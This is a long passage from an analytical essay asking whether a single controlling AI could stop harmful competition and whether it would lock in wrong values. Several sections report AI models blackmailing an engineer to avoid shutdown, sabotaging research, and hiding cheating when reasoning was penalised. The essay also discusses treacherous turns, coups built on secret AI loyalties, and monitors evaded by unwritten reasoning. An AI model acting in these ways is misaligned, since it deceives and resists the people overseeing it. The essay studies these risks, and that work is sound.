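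If the first premise is false, nobody needs the AI. If any of the others is false, the remedy fails or is unnecessary in that form. If someone gives each of those five an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it are true, the chance that all five hold is 0.8^5, or about 33%. A person can therefore find every step quite plausible and still expect the plan as a whole to fail. At 90% each, the chance that all five hold is 59%.

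### How much power does each job need?

The second premise treats the forces as one enemy, but an AI would have to do something different about each:

| Force | What the AI would do | What it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Multipolar trap | Check that people keep an agreement, and penalise those who don't | Reliable inspection and a large enough penalty |
| Locust-like agents | Prevent anyone from creating them, or contain them | A presence everywhere they could arise, and superior force |
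| Bad proxy | Find out what the target leaves out, and change it | Knowledge of what people value, and authority over the target |
| Harmful feedback | Weaken the loop before it passes its threshold | Influence over the systems that form the loop |

An AI would need the least power to deal with traps, because the people in them want to get out. A fine of $300 a month is enough to make the fish farmers keep their filters on if the AI catches every violation. If it catches one in ten, the fine has to be above $2,990. Each farmer could deposit enough to cover the fine when signing the pact, and the AI would then need only sensors in the pipes and control of the account. It wouldn't have to be smarter than the farmers or understand their goals in life.

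An arms race is harder to police, because governments hide their weapons and a great power can refuse to pay a fine. But each side would still want the enforcer, because it would prefer a reliable agreement to the race.

Locust-like agents don't want an agreement, so an AI would have to stop them from arising at all. This gets harder as the number of places where they could arise grows. Suppose there are a million independent settlements, each with a one-in-a-million chance per century of producing a locust that escapes. The chance of at least one escape is then 63% per century. To bring this down to 1%, the AI would have to cut each settlement's risk to about one in 100 million.

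The AI would also have to act before the locusts launched. If a probe left at 99% of light speed and the AI sent a pursuer a year later at 99.9%, the pursuer would need 110 years to catch up. A pursuer that was no faster than the probe would never catch it. Locusts would also presumably send many probes in different directions. If defenders have the advantage, the AI could let the probes go and defend the galaxies it already held, but it would lose whatever the locusts reached first.

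An AI needs knowledge more than force to replace a bad proxy. In the video service example, it would have to notice that users' well-being was falling and change the target. The owners might welcome the change if they had chosen revenue only because it was easy to measure. But if they wanted the revenue for themselves, the AI would have to overrule them, which requires authority as well as knowledge.

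Some harmful feedback loops could be stopped with a small adjustment. In Qiu and colleagues' model, a slight fall in trust can be enough to make the feedback die out. The developers of a few popular chatbots could bring this about without any power to govern. Gradual disempowerment is harder to fix, because part of the problem is that people hand decisions over to AI. An AI that took charge of government to protect people's influence could easily complete that handover.

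So the second premise is true for locusts, and for selection wherever untaxed competitors could outgrow the rest. It is mostly false for the everyday traps that make up most of Alexander's essay, which don't require a Gardener even though they are the most familiar reason for wanting one.

### Could an AI gain that much reach?

In one route Bostrom describes, a developer uses a technological lead to stop everyone else from catching up. Support for a singleton might also build gradually as the problems got worse, or quickly after a disaster, as the League of Nations and the United Nations each followed a world war. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, partly because human societies have grown from small bands into states and international organisations. This trend is weak evidence about the final step to a singleton, because states often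 grew to fight other states, and a world government would have no such rival to unite people.

Taking control by force would be dangerous even with good intentions, because rivals who saw it coming would have a reason to attack first. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI alignment researcher, has suggested a more limited plan, in which someone uses AI for a single "pivotal act" that prevents everybody else from building a destructive AI. He gives the example of burning all the GPUs, the chips that AI runs on, to show roughly how much power this would take, but he doesn't recommend doing it. Carlsmith asks what else an AI with that much power could do, and quite possibly any AI strong enough for the single act would also be strong enough to take over.

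Carl Shulman, later one of the authors of *AGI and Lock-in*, worked out a more peaceful route. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considers two countries that distrust each other, each with a government run by copies of its own digital mind. They want to ban a dangerous technology but can't rely on each other's word. Shulman suggests the following system:

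- Each country contributes copies of its mind to joint inspection teams, which run inside a program whose code both sides can read.
- All the members of a team watch the same sensor feeds, and any one of them can alert the world to a violation.
- Their messages are short and public, so that nobody can easily hide a code in them.
- The inspectors regularly return to a saved state, so they don't keep military secrets they have come across.

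The members could turn this scheme into a singleton without a war by adding countries and letting the teams inspect more. The scheme was written for brain emulations, but developers can already copy and restart language models at will. They can't yet show a rival government that a model has no hidden loyalty to the people who trained it, and until they can, the rival would be foolish to let the inspectors in.

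An AI that gained worldwide reach could probably keep it for a long time if its copies stayed loyal, for the reasons given in the last section. The third premise is therefore plausible as a claim about what advanced AI could do. It is much less plausible that an AI would gain that reach through a process most people had agreed to.

### Would selection start again inside?

A singleton could remove every outside rival and still have competition within it. It would consist of billions of copies and sub-agents, and would have to decide which of them got more computing power. If it gave more to those that reported good results, it would favour agents that were good at producing such reports, whether or not they did good work.

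Suppose one sub-agent in a million has a slight tendency to seek a bigger budget, and this makes its type grow 1% faster than the others each time the system allocates resources. After about 1,390 rounds, its type makes up half the population. With one round a day, that takes less than four years, and it can happen without anyone planning a rebellion.

Shulman's main defence is the kind of reset described in the last section, in which each copy works only briefly before a fresh one replaces it. If resets happened every 100 rounds, the budget-seekers would grow from one in a million to fewer than three in a million before a reset removed them. Emulations that accepted this would belong to what Shulman calls a *superorganism*, a group of related minds willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims.

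Shulman expects competition to favour such groups. They could save a worker's mind at its most alert, copy it for every short task and delete each copy afterwards, which might multiply output several times. They might also be more willing to fight, because a superorganism could replace its losses from saved copies. It could regard a surprise attack that destroyed an enemy as worthwhile and its own losses as routine, even if retaliation killed 90% of the attackers, which ordinary people would see as a disaster.

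But one advantage Shulman gives superorganisms conflicts with the defence against drift. He suggests they could train thousands or millions of copies in different ways, find those that perform best, and use them as the template for the next generation. This is a form of selection, so if the budget-seekers scored highest on the chosen measure, the system might pick one of them as the template, and the entire next generation would share its tendency. A system that always returned to its original template would avoid this but would stop learning from its most successful members. Shulman also wants superorganisms to test copies' loyalty thoroughly, which would help against flaws the testers knew how to find.

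Hanson makes a related objection in his reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*. Copies that adapt to different jobs learn different things and may be hard to merge back into one mind. A single version that is best on average may be worse at every job than a specialist in that job. Hanson also observes that organisms and organisations share values closely within a brain or a team, but much less across a species or a nation. He thinks property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the benefits of coordination with fewer resources.

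Hanson's pattern may not hold for AI, because evolution worked without saved copies or any way to inspect a mind directly. His point about learning is stronger, and distance makes it stronger still. Light takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, so an agent on one side would wait about 200,000 years for an answer from the other. A galactic singleton would therefore be a large number of local rulers who had started out with the same values.

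Internal selection is still easier to manage than open competition, because the centre decides what gets rewarded. It can set budgets by fixed rules, audit reports at random and forbid sub-agents to copy themselves. These measures work only as well as the centre can tell good work from work that looks good. A singleton would therefore replace competition between rivals with a very large version of the proxy problem.

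Shulman also worries about the period before a singleton forms. Groups of emulations competing to survive would have to try risky changes to their own minds, including changes that made them more productive but might alter their values. By the time they could coordinate, they might no longer want anything humans would recognise as good. He therefore recommends choosing and testing the earliest emulations very carefully, so that whatever develops from them starts with decent values.

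### Can people give an AI good goals?

In 2025 Anthropic found that AI models from several companies sometimes did terrible things in fictional dilemmas. Some blackmailed an engineer who was about to shut them down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried out ways of preventing this. They gave extra training to Claude Sonnet 4, one of the company's older models, and then tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. These are its average rates of misbehaviour:

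| Extra training | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons | 3% |
| Nearly three times as much training on examples with reasons | 1% |
| A much smaller set of conversations in which an AI advised people on their own dilemmas | 1% |

The most encouraging result came from training the model on conversations in which it advised a person facing a dilemma. These conversations looked very little like the tests, in which the model had to act for itself, yet they improved its behaviour there. The model trained this way also did best on a broader audit of its behaviour. Training on imitations of the tests improved the test scores but made little difference to that audit, so developers who relied on such training could have hidden the problem while believing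 they had solved it.

The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude drafted it, then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should act and why. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the rewriting, misbehaviour rose from 1% to 19%. In their other experiments, training models on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%.

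Google got a worse result in a small training run that was not part of any released model. It accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to what the model wrote in its reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Terms associated with cheating became 61% less common in the reasoning, but signs of cheating in the solutions became 26% more common, and the share of cheats that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4% (Google, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*).

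If those signs reliably indicate the number of cheats, silent cheating roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1). Anyone who judged this run by reading the model's reasoning would have concluded that the model was becoming more honest. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept mentioning its cheats about as often as before.

This method of checking may be getting weaker anyway. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Lindsey's team is therefore putting more work into reading models' internal activity directly. He also writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character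 often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Lindsey and Kutasov both work on Anthropic's models, and their findings are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues show that some kinds of training carry over to new situations, while Lindsey warns that much training does not. Even in *Teaching Claude Why*, models were more likely to misbehave in one test when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. They also gave different answers when asked what "Claude" believed and what they themselves believed. The Claude character's good values are less reassuring if the model can step out of that character.

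Some evidence about present-day models is also encouraging. Dragan and Popa report that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, though it occasionally tried to game its grading during training. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a new report which finds that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic thought most language models were already "pretty well aligned". He said he would probably trust Claude 3 Opus over a typical human to work out what it would value on reflection, but he remained very worried about future systems.

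### From a good assistant to a ruler

Hubinger's position makes sense because a ruler has to meet a much higher standard than an assistant. Suppose an AI behaves well in all of 3,000 independent tests. At the usual 95% confidence level, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. At that rate, an AI given 1,000 real opportunities to abuse its power would have a 63% chance of doing so at least once. A chatbot that fails this often might still be useful, but one failure by a singleton could be impossible to undo.

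More tests would lower that figure only if the test conditions resembled the real ones. Carlsmith (2025) points out in *Giving AIs safe motivations* that developers need an AI to behave well even when going rogue would succeed, but can safely train and test it only when going rogue would fail. They therefore can't safely test whether an AI that had taken over the world would give back control. An AI with bad goals would also have a reason to behave well until it was strong enough to win, and only then turn against people, which Bostrom calls a "treacherous turn" in *Superintelligence*.

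This difficulty depends on how much power people give the AI. One that reads sensors in fish farms will never have a chance to seize the world, so its owners can learn almost everything they need to know by watching it work. Tests are least informative for the jobs that require the most power. The results from 2026 are therefore quite encouraging for a limited enforcer, but they are very little evidence about whether anyone could trust a Gardener.

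The AI would also have to keep its goals as it became more capable. In *Teaching Claude Why*, the benefits of training a model on documents about the constitution lasted through a later stage of training with rewards. But that stage rewarded harmless behaviour, so the experiment didn't test whether good values can last when training rewards bad behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training encouraged cheating, and they describe aligning superintelligent AI as an unsolved problem.

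An AI that improves itself would have to solve that problem for each successor. If every new generation had a 99% chance of inheriting its predecessor's goals intact, those goals would have a 37% chance of surviving 100 generations. If the chance per generation were 99.9%, they would have a 90% chance. An AI with good goals would want to be careful, and it might be far better at alignment than we are. It could also refuse to build a successor it didn't understand. But it could safely wait only if no rival was about to overtake it, so the fifth premise partly depends on the third.

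### Would it arrive in time?

Competition also affects who builds the AI. Suppose two companies each need 12 months to develop a new generation of AI, and one spends another three months making sure each generation is safe. After five years, the careful company has finished four generations and its rival five. If the first AI capable of taking control comes from whoever is ahead, it will come from the company that did less checking. The competition that a Gardener is meant to control therefore also makes a bad Gardener more likely.

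The careful company could start with a lead, or its checks might improve its products enough to cover their cost. But safety work can't always be done in advance, because new designs bring new problems. If the company skips the checks to stay ahead, it loses what made it worth supporting.

AI could shorten the checks. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They used Claude Opus 4.8 to run automated researchers, each working on one known failure, such as deception or flattery. Each one searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a model for about 30 minutes and used the results to improve the method. The automated researchers significantly reduced all ten failures studied, and their best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They did better than 28 experienced human researchers, who had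 up to eight hours each to develop methods.

If help of this kind cut the extra three months to one week, the careful company would take about 50 generations to fall one generation behind, instead of four. But AI also speeds up capabilities research, which makes models more capable. If both kinds of work became 12 times faster, the careful company would again fall one generation behind after four generations, but in five months instead of five years. So automated research helps only if it speeds up safety work more than capabilities research.

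There is some reason to doubt that it will. Chen and colleagues chose failures that public benchmarks can measure, so the automated researchers could see whether they were succeeding, but no benchmark can test whether a superintelligent AI is waiting for a chance to take over. On problems like that, an automated researcher that was subtly mistaken or dishonest could produce work that humans wrongly approved.

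The best reply to the timing problem is to enforce an agreement among AI developers first and leave policing a galaxy until later. Enforcing the agreement takes much less power, and the developers could use fairly simple AI systems that people already know how to test. If those systems made a slowdown reliable, the careful company could spend three months or three years on checks without falling behind. Nobody would have to trust a superintelligence until researchers had found much better ways of examining one.

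This reply is persuasive if the developers mainly fear one another. It is weaker if one of them wants to win regardless of the consequences, or if someone could build a dangerous AI in secret with equipment that inspectors would miss. It also means people would have to solve the most urgent coordination problem before the Gardener existed, with whatever institutions and limited AI they had at the time.

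## Would the controlling AI lock in the wrong values itself?

Suppose researchers solve the problems described in the last section, and an AI with worldwide power faithfully pursues the goals its makers gave it. It can keep values from eroding for as long as civilisation lasts if those goals are good, but nobody will be able to correct it if they are bad, because an AI that its opponents could overrule could do little to stop determined competitors.

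### A controlling AI in 1800

In 1800, Americans held about 900,000 people in slavery, and by 1860 they held nearly four million. If the United States had owned an all-powerful AI in 1800 and told it to protect the nation's values for ever, the AI would probably have protected slavery too.

More enlightened makers would have done better, but by less than one might hope. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines showing the America of 2000 to people from 1800. The abolitionists among them might be glad that slavery had ended, but most would recoil from marriages between black and white people, and some might wonder whether abolition had been a good idea if it led to this. An AI that took its values from the abolitionists might have freed the slaves and then permanently banned such marriages.

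The AI would also have blocked the ways slavery ended. Enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue rebelled in 1791 and founded Haiti in 1804. Britain used its navy and diplomats to make other countries give up the slave trade. The United States fought a civil war. An AI that kept the peace would have prevented the rebellion and the war, and a world with one ruler would have had no foreign power to apply pressure.

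Yudkowsky expects later generations to be just as horrified by something we consider normal. His guesses include keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school.

### Who would end up in charge?

The AI's makers might not be the people who end up using it. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three dangers that arise because AI could free a would-be dictator from needing other people's cooperation:

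- A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AIs that are loyal to the leader personally and would carry out an illegal order.
- Someone could build a secret loyalty into AI systems that everyone else relies on, and those systems might pass it on to their successors.
- A small group could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

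A controlling AI would make all of these problems worse. It could do the work of an army, few people would understand its training, and no other AI would match it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend training AIs to refuse to help with coups, checking them for secret loyalties and sharing access to the strongest systems among several groups. The first two measures would also suit a controlling AI. But if several groups each had an equally strong AI, none of those AIs could control the others. The nearest equivalent to sharing access would be a single AI that acted only when several independent groups approved.

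A coup would also narrow the range of values with any influence. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the fewer people hold power, the less likely it is that any of them has the right moral view. If 1% of people have it, there is about a 10% chance that a random group of ten rulers includes at least one of them, and a random group of 1,000 almost certainly does. These figures assume random selection, but people who seize power are not a random sample.

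Carlsmith is uneasy about the wish for total control, even in decent people. He finds in Yudkowsky's writing a view of the future in which an agent is little more than a set of values and the power to act on them. On this view, an AI that wants to rule the universe is doing much the same as the people who hoped to rule it first, and they can object only that it has the wrong values. The view also weakens an ordinary reason for sharing power, that somebody else might use it more wisely. If AI can make anyone as wise as they like, candidates for power differ only in their deepest values, and people tend to trust their own.

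Carlsmith thinks this leaves out what people learned from the terrible suffering under rulers like Stalin. Many people want power for its own sake and invent noble reasons for having it, so we have good reason to value pluralism, individual rights, and checks and balances. He doesn't reject all control, and he leaves open how much of it a serious enough threat would justify. The example of 1800 adds to his case, because checks and balances also restrain rulers who mean well but are wrong.

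### What if nobody is left to disagree?

Even good values might go wrong if no outsiders remained to question them. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, warns that automatic censorship and AI lie detectors could soon make it possible to enforce one outlook everywhere, permanently. He adds that people might not notice the decisive moment, because society could carry on much as before for a long time afterwards.

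Hanson thinks a milder version of this is already happening without AI. In *Our Big Oops*, he argues that variety and selection keep cultures from going wrong, but only if they are strong enough for the rate at which cultures and their circumstances change. Three hundred years ago the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures. They changed slowly, and when one adopted harmful norms, war, famine or disease soon allowed its neighbours to replace it. Today the economy doubles in less than 20 years and activists keep changing norms, but hardly any culture dies out. The peasant cultures have merged into a few hundred national ones and then, Hanson argues, into a single culture shared by the world's elites.

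Suppose every culture has a 1% chance in each generation of adopting a norm that will eventually ruin it. With 1,000 separate cultures, about ten adopt such a norm in each generation, and others take their place. If there is only one culture, it has a 63% chance of adopting such a norm within 100 generations, and no other culture is left to replace it.

Hanson's main example is falling birth rates, which he expects to shrink the world's population and economy until innovation almost stops. Small religious groups with large families, such as the Amish, would then take over. A group of 400,000 people that doubled every 20 years would number about 13 billion after three centuries.

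Hanson uses "maladaptive" to mean bad for a culture's survival, and a maladaptive trend can still be good. The trends he suspects include more leisure, more democracy and less war, which most people would want to keep. He also seems to exaggerate how far the world has become a single culture, since countries still disagree sharply about religion, sex and government. But his argument is a problem for anyone who wants an AI to end competition. Alexander fears that selection will destroy what we value, but if Hanson is right, our values may also go wrong without it. An AI that ended selection between cultures would have to replace part of what selection does by noticing which norms were ruining people, and it could do that only if it had the right idea of what counts as ruining someone.

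### What people would want if they knew more

Yudkowsky proposes not giving the AI a list of values. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Giving him box A would do what he asked without giving him what he wanted.

The AI would apply this idea to all of humanity. It would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had spent longer growing up together. Then it would act on the wishes they had in common, which Yudkowsky calls humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*, or CEV.

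In 1800, this would have been much better than a list of American values. The AI would have counted the wishes of enslaved people and corrected the slaveholders' false beliefs about them. Whether the slaveholders would then have given up slavery depends on what else they cared about.

The programmers choose the starting point, and Yudkowsky admits that their choice could make a huge difference. He would start with everyone alive and let them decide whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees. He intends the first version only to ask people what they want instead. It could replace itself with a constitution or a different AI, or shut down.

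If people's wishes diverge, the AI should leave their options open. If the wishes are too chaotic to work out, it should stop, safely and visibly. The rules for measuring agreement differ from a majority vote, since a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. Preventing something should also take less agreement than bringing it about. Yudkowsky already had doubts about these rules when he published them. Stopping is a sensible precaution, but it would leave the world with all the competition the AI was supposed to control.

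Yudkowsky also worries that people might converge on something terrible. If 80% of them turned out to be selfish at heart, that majority might agree that anyone can do as they like with their own computers, including creating minds and torturing them. They might also exclude the other 20% from any further say. He refuses to add a bill of rights to prevent this, because he thinks he would get at least three out of ten rights wrong.

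He suggests a final safeguard, a *Last Judge* who looks at the predicted outcome and can only approve it or stop the AI. But a judge from 1800 who was shown the year 2000 might have rejected it. An easily shocked judge would let the values of the past block the future, but a judge who tolerated anything would give no protection. A Last Judge is probably best used to catch gross technical failures, such as an AI that is about to kill everyone.

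### Would people come to agree?

CEV depends on people's considered wishes having a lot in common. MacAskill and Moorhouse review the reasons for expecting this and find most of them weak.

People agree that health, wealth and freedom are good. But these things are useful for almost any purpose, so the agreement may not last once people have plenty of them. A life designed for the greatest possible pleasure might look nothing like one designed to satisfy as many preferences as possible. People also haven't thought about morality for very long, and their views could move much further apart as they think about it more.

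Moral progress is another reason for hope, since much of the world has turned against slavery and towards democracy. But we judge progress by the values that history happened to give us. If Germany had won the Second World War, people might now see a different trend as progress. Some of the improvement also happened because the victims protested. People kill about 200 million chickens a day, and chickens can't protest. Neither could digital minds designed never to complain.

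Superintelligent advisers could correct people's factual errors and bad logic. With enough computing power, each person could simulate billions of versions of themselves thinking for millions of years. But many people would only want advice that stayed within their own religion or politics, and others wouldn't act on conclusions that seemed alien to them. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare explaining such conclusions to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC.

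Great wealth has so far done little to make people more generous. The world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that. People might become more generous if they had everything they wanted for themselves and plenty left over, but some might never run out of selfish things to buy, especially if they wanted more galaxies than their rivals.

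The deeper question is whether moral facts exist independently of what anyone thinks. If they do, careful thinkers from different backgrounds might discover them, but MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the truth to be so strange that many people would refuse to act on it. If they don't, people have less reason to reach the same moral views. Even two people who agree that only pleasure matters could disagree about which of the countless possible experiences is best.

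MacAskill used to think that the future, if humanity survives, would achieve less than 1% of its potential value in expectation. These arguments, along with the possibility of compromise, have raised his estimate to between 5% and 10%. The estimate is still low because he thinks people would have to agree on a great many questions to reach one of the best futures. They would need far less agreement to avoid the worst ones, since people who disagree completely about what to do with a galaxy can still agree not to allow slavery in it.

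MacAskill and Moorhouse use a rough calculation to argue against the pessimistic conclusion that the only way to get a good future is to seize control personally. If people never converge, someone with a billionth of the world's power who increases it a hundredfold would raise the value of the future, by their own standards, to about a millionth of what total control would bring. If people do converge, the same person could probably achieve more by making everyone's future slightly safer or better.

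This should persuade most people, but MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge an exception for anyone who could multiply their power enormously. Someone with a 1% chance of taking over a controlling AI could expect 10,000 times as much from that chance as from that millionth. So the argument is weakest for the heads of leading AI projects, who would have the best chance of taking control.

### Taking time to decide

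Ord and MacAskill would prefer humanity to wait. *For A Deep Reflection* quotes the passage from *The Precipice* in which Ord imagines people, once safe from catastrophe, taking time to think about which future they want. He calls this the Long Reflection. *Is Optimal Reflection Competitive with Extinction Risk Reduction?* says it could last from centuries to millions of years, and that people would put off any irrevocable choice until it was over. A research agenda excerpted in *Quotes about the long reflection* gives spreading to the stars as an example of such a choice, and leaves open how to organise the reflection.

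This would take a long time even if superintelligent AI did the thinking, because people need time to follow the arguments and find out what it is like to live by the conclusions. An AI might get through a thousand years of moral philosophy in an afternoon, but people would then have to take its conclusions on trust.

Whoever holds power when the reflection begins will decide who takes part and which choices have to wait. If people still disagree at the end, Ord suggests looking for the future that best reconciles their views, which amounts to a negotiation.

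The main difficulty is that any pause for reflection leaves some set of rules in force, and the people those rules harm go on being harmed until it ends. Slaveholders in 1800 might have been quite happy with a long reflection on slavery if they could keep their slaves until it was over.

Somebody would also have to restrain those who didn't want to wait. Bostrom thinks a worldwide ban on advanced AI would be more likely to become permanent than one company's decision to pause, because the agencies enforcing a ban might gain power and want to keep it. Whoever guarded the Long Reflection might also want to keep their power, and after a few thousand years they might have little interest in ending it. Hanson's argument applies too, since he would expect norms to drift in a safe, rich and united world. Both dangers would be smaller if people reflected in many separate communities that could try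 different ways of life, with only a few shared rules against violence and irreversible acts.

### Rules that people can change

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman prefer institutions that change only through endorsed routes, such as votes or moral argument. The US Constitution was an early attempt at one, and it shows how much such an institution depends on who designs those routes. The framers let the states decide who could vote, and the states with the most slaves did not let them vote. The framers also barred any amendment before 1808 that would have let Congress ban the import of slaves.

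An amendment to the US Constitution needed the approval of three-quarters of the states. In 1860 that meant 25 out of 33, and only 18 were free states. So an AI that enforced the Constitution perfectly would have stopped the South from leaving the Union and kept slavery legal there. The states ratified the amendment abolishing slavery only after the South had lost the Civil War.

When people don't reach agreement under such a system, the existing rules stay in place. That is fine if the rules are tolerable. A lower threshold would make bad rules easier to remove, but would also make it easier for a temporary majority to abolish elections.

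Digital minds would make voting harder still. MacAskill expects that the vast majority of the beings we create will be AIs, whose designers will be able to choose their preferences. If eight billion humans shared the vote with ten billion AIs built to approve of the current rules, the AIs would have 56% of the votes, and the rules would survive even if every human wanted to change them. If the AIs had interests of their own but couldn't vote, they would be in the position of slaves.

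Relying on moral argument to change values has a similar problem, because somebody has to judge which arguments are good. If the controlling AI is the judge, it may dismiss the same arguments its makers would have dismissed.

### Trading instead of agreeing

Through moral trade, people can sometimes each get most of what they want without agreeing on values. In an example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about litter. Bob starts recycling, Annie stops dropping litter, and both think the world has improved.

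The gains could be far larger in space. Suppose most people want a pleasant, familiar utopia, while a small minority wants as much happiness as possible everywhere. The majority could have the Milky Way while the minority has the other galaxies, and each group would consider the result close to ideal. Even if the minority owned only 1% of everything, it could trade its share of the Milky Way for distant galaxies that the majority hardly cared about.

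Moral trade has helped to end slavery. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in 1833, it agreed to pay the slave owners £20 million, about 40% of the government's annual spending. The owners didn't have to admit that slavery was wrong. But the people they had enslaved received no compensation, because the trade started from what each side legally owned. Animals and future people would be in the same position in any later bargain, and could get only what others were willing to buy for them.

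Trade also does little for groups that want the same resources for different purposes. If two religions each want to fill every galaxy with worshippers of their own god, neither has much to offer the other. Trade helps more when a mixed result can satisfy both groups. For example, if one group values bliss and another values wisdom, they can create beings who have both.

Threats are a more serious problem. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to torture some unless he pays her. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that even a few such threats could ruin the future if people carried them out. Suppose 99% of resources go to good things and 1% to carrying out threats, and each unit of suffering counts as much as 100 units of happiness. The total value is 99 − 100 = −1, so an empty universe would be slightly better. An AI could enforce a ban on threats without deciding what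 anyone should value, so this is one of the better jobs for a limited enforcer. But MacAskill and Moorhouse aren't sure that everyone would accept the ban or that it would last.

### Should human norms prevail at any cost?

All of these proposals begin with human wishes, and Bostrom doubts that we should insist on those wishes. He thinks there is probably a "cosmic host", one or more beings whose preferences and agreements dominate reality on the largest scale. These might be advanced civilisations in a very large universe, the creators of a simulation we live in, or gods. They may have worked out norms for living together, as countries have.

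If so, Bostrom argues, we would have reason to respect those norms and to build an AI that does too. One reason is prudence, since the host might treat our AI according to how it behaves. Another is ordinary decency, as when a guest follows the rules of the house. The host may also know more about morality than we do, as it presumably knows more about everything else. Bostrom concludes that our AI should be modest and cooperative, and that we should be willing to let it defer to norms other than our own.

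Bostrom points out that we would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred. An AI serving human values could therefore leave a great deal for others with little loss to most people.

Deference is riskier. In 1800 most of the world's powerful states allowed slavery in some form, and a country that deferred to them would have allowed it too. The strongest beings in the universe might have become so by winning the kind of competition that rewards locust-like values. Bostrom suggests that morality may depend on an idealised version of the host's norms, which would help, but we know even less about those idealised norms than about the host. The argument is a good reason not to build an AI that takes everything it can reach, but it gives the AI's makers very little guidance on what else to do, and they could easily mistake their own preferences for the host's.

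### Present values or ideals?

The makers would still have to choose whether the AI follows people's current values or the ones they aspire to. Nikita Kazeev and Bui Nhat Huyen Phan argue for aspirations in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, a June 2026 paper about AI assistants. People say they want honesty, but they tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, so an assistant trained on those ratings learns to flatter.

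Following everyone's present values would also mean following some cruel ones. Kazeev and Phan cite estimates that about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 suffer violent punishment in any given month, and that about 30% of adults think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. Sex between consenting adults of the same sex is a crime in 67 countries. An AI that adapted to local opinion would have to either endorse such views where they are common or overrule them.

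Kazeev and Phan therefore propose a minimum standard for every AI, which is to solve people's problems competently, but only in ways that are accurate, honest and lawful. Beyond that, an AI can adapt to local values, such as how much people owe their parents. They prefer this standard to CEV because researchers can already test an AI for accuracy, whereas nobody can check what an idealised humanity would want. An AI following CEV might also decide to deceive people for their own good, which the minimum standard forbids.

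They admit that the standard comes from a particular tradition, but reply that it can be checked against something other than public opinion. That is a good answer for accuracy but a less good one for lawfulness, by which they mean that rules apply predictably to everyone. They accept that a predictable law can be unjust. An accurate, honest and lawful AI in 1850 would have contradicted slaveholders' false claims about black people, but nothing in the standard would have stopped it from helping to run a plantation. The standard suits an assistant in a society whose laws are decent and open to change. An AI ruler would need more, because it would enforce the laws itself.

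An AI that followed the values of its time would have supported slavery in 1800. It might have turned against slavery as opinion changed, though perhaps slowly, like the assistants in the DeepMind simulation. An AI that followed ideals might have opposed slavery from the start. But it might also have enforced some ideal of its makers that we would now find appalling, and kept enforcing it after everyone else had given it up.

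How dangerous that is depends on the AI's job. People can ignore an adviser, so an AI that only advises can safely tell them where their ideals seem to lead. An AI that rules should have to get living people's consent before it acts on those ideals. But if only citizens' consent had counted in 1800, slaveholders could have blocked abolition while the people they enslaved had no say. Before switching the AI on, its makers would have to decide whose consent it needs, and they could wrongly exclude digital minds in the same way.

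## Could treaties, law and many AIs do the job without a single ruler?

A single ruler is dangerous mainly because nobody else can correct it. If power stays divided among many countries, companies and AIs, people can still resist any one of them. But divided power also allows the competition that made people want a ruler.

Stopping some of the harmful forces doesn't require a single ruler. Agreements can end multipolar traps, because the people in them want to get out. Divided power may be better than a ruler at exposing bad proxies. If ten countries judge their schools in ten different ways, parents and ministers can compare the results, and one country's mistake needn't spread to the rest. Competing chatbots also offer some protection against harmful feedback, as long as people are willing to switch. Slow selection is harder to stop when power is divided, because every independent power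 can let its fastest growers do as they like. Agents with locust-like values are the hardest case, because they have no reason to join an agreement.

### How could AIs enforce a treaty?

Treaties often fail because the parties can't check on each other. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned germ weapons but set up no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran an enormous germ-weapons programme. AI could make this sort of cheating much harder. An AI-enforced agreement might work like this:

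1. The parties agree on the terms, on what counts as a violation, and on how they can change the terms later.
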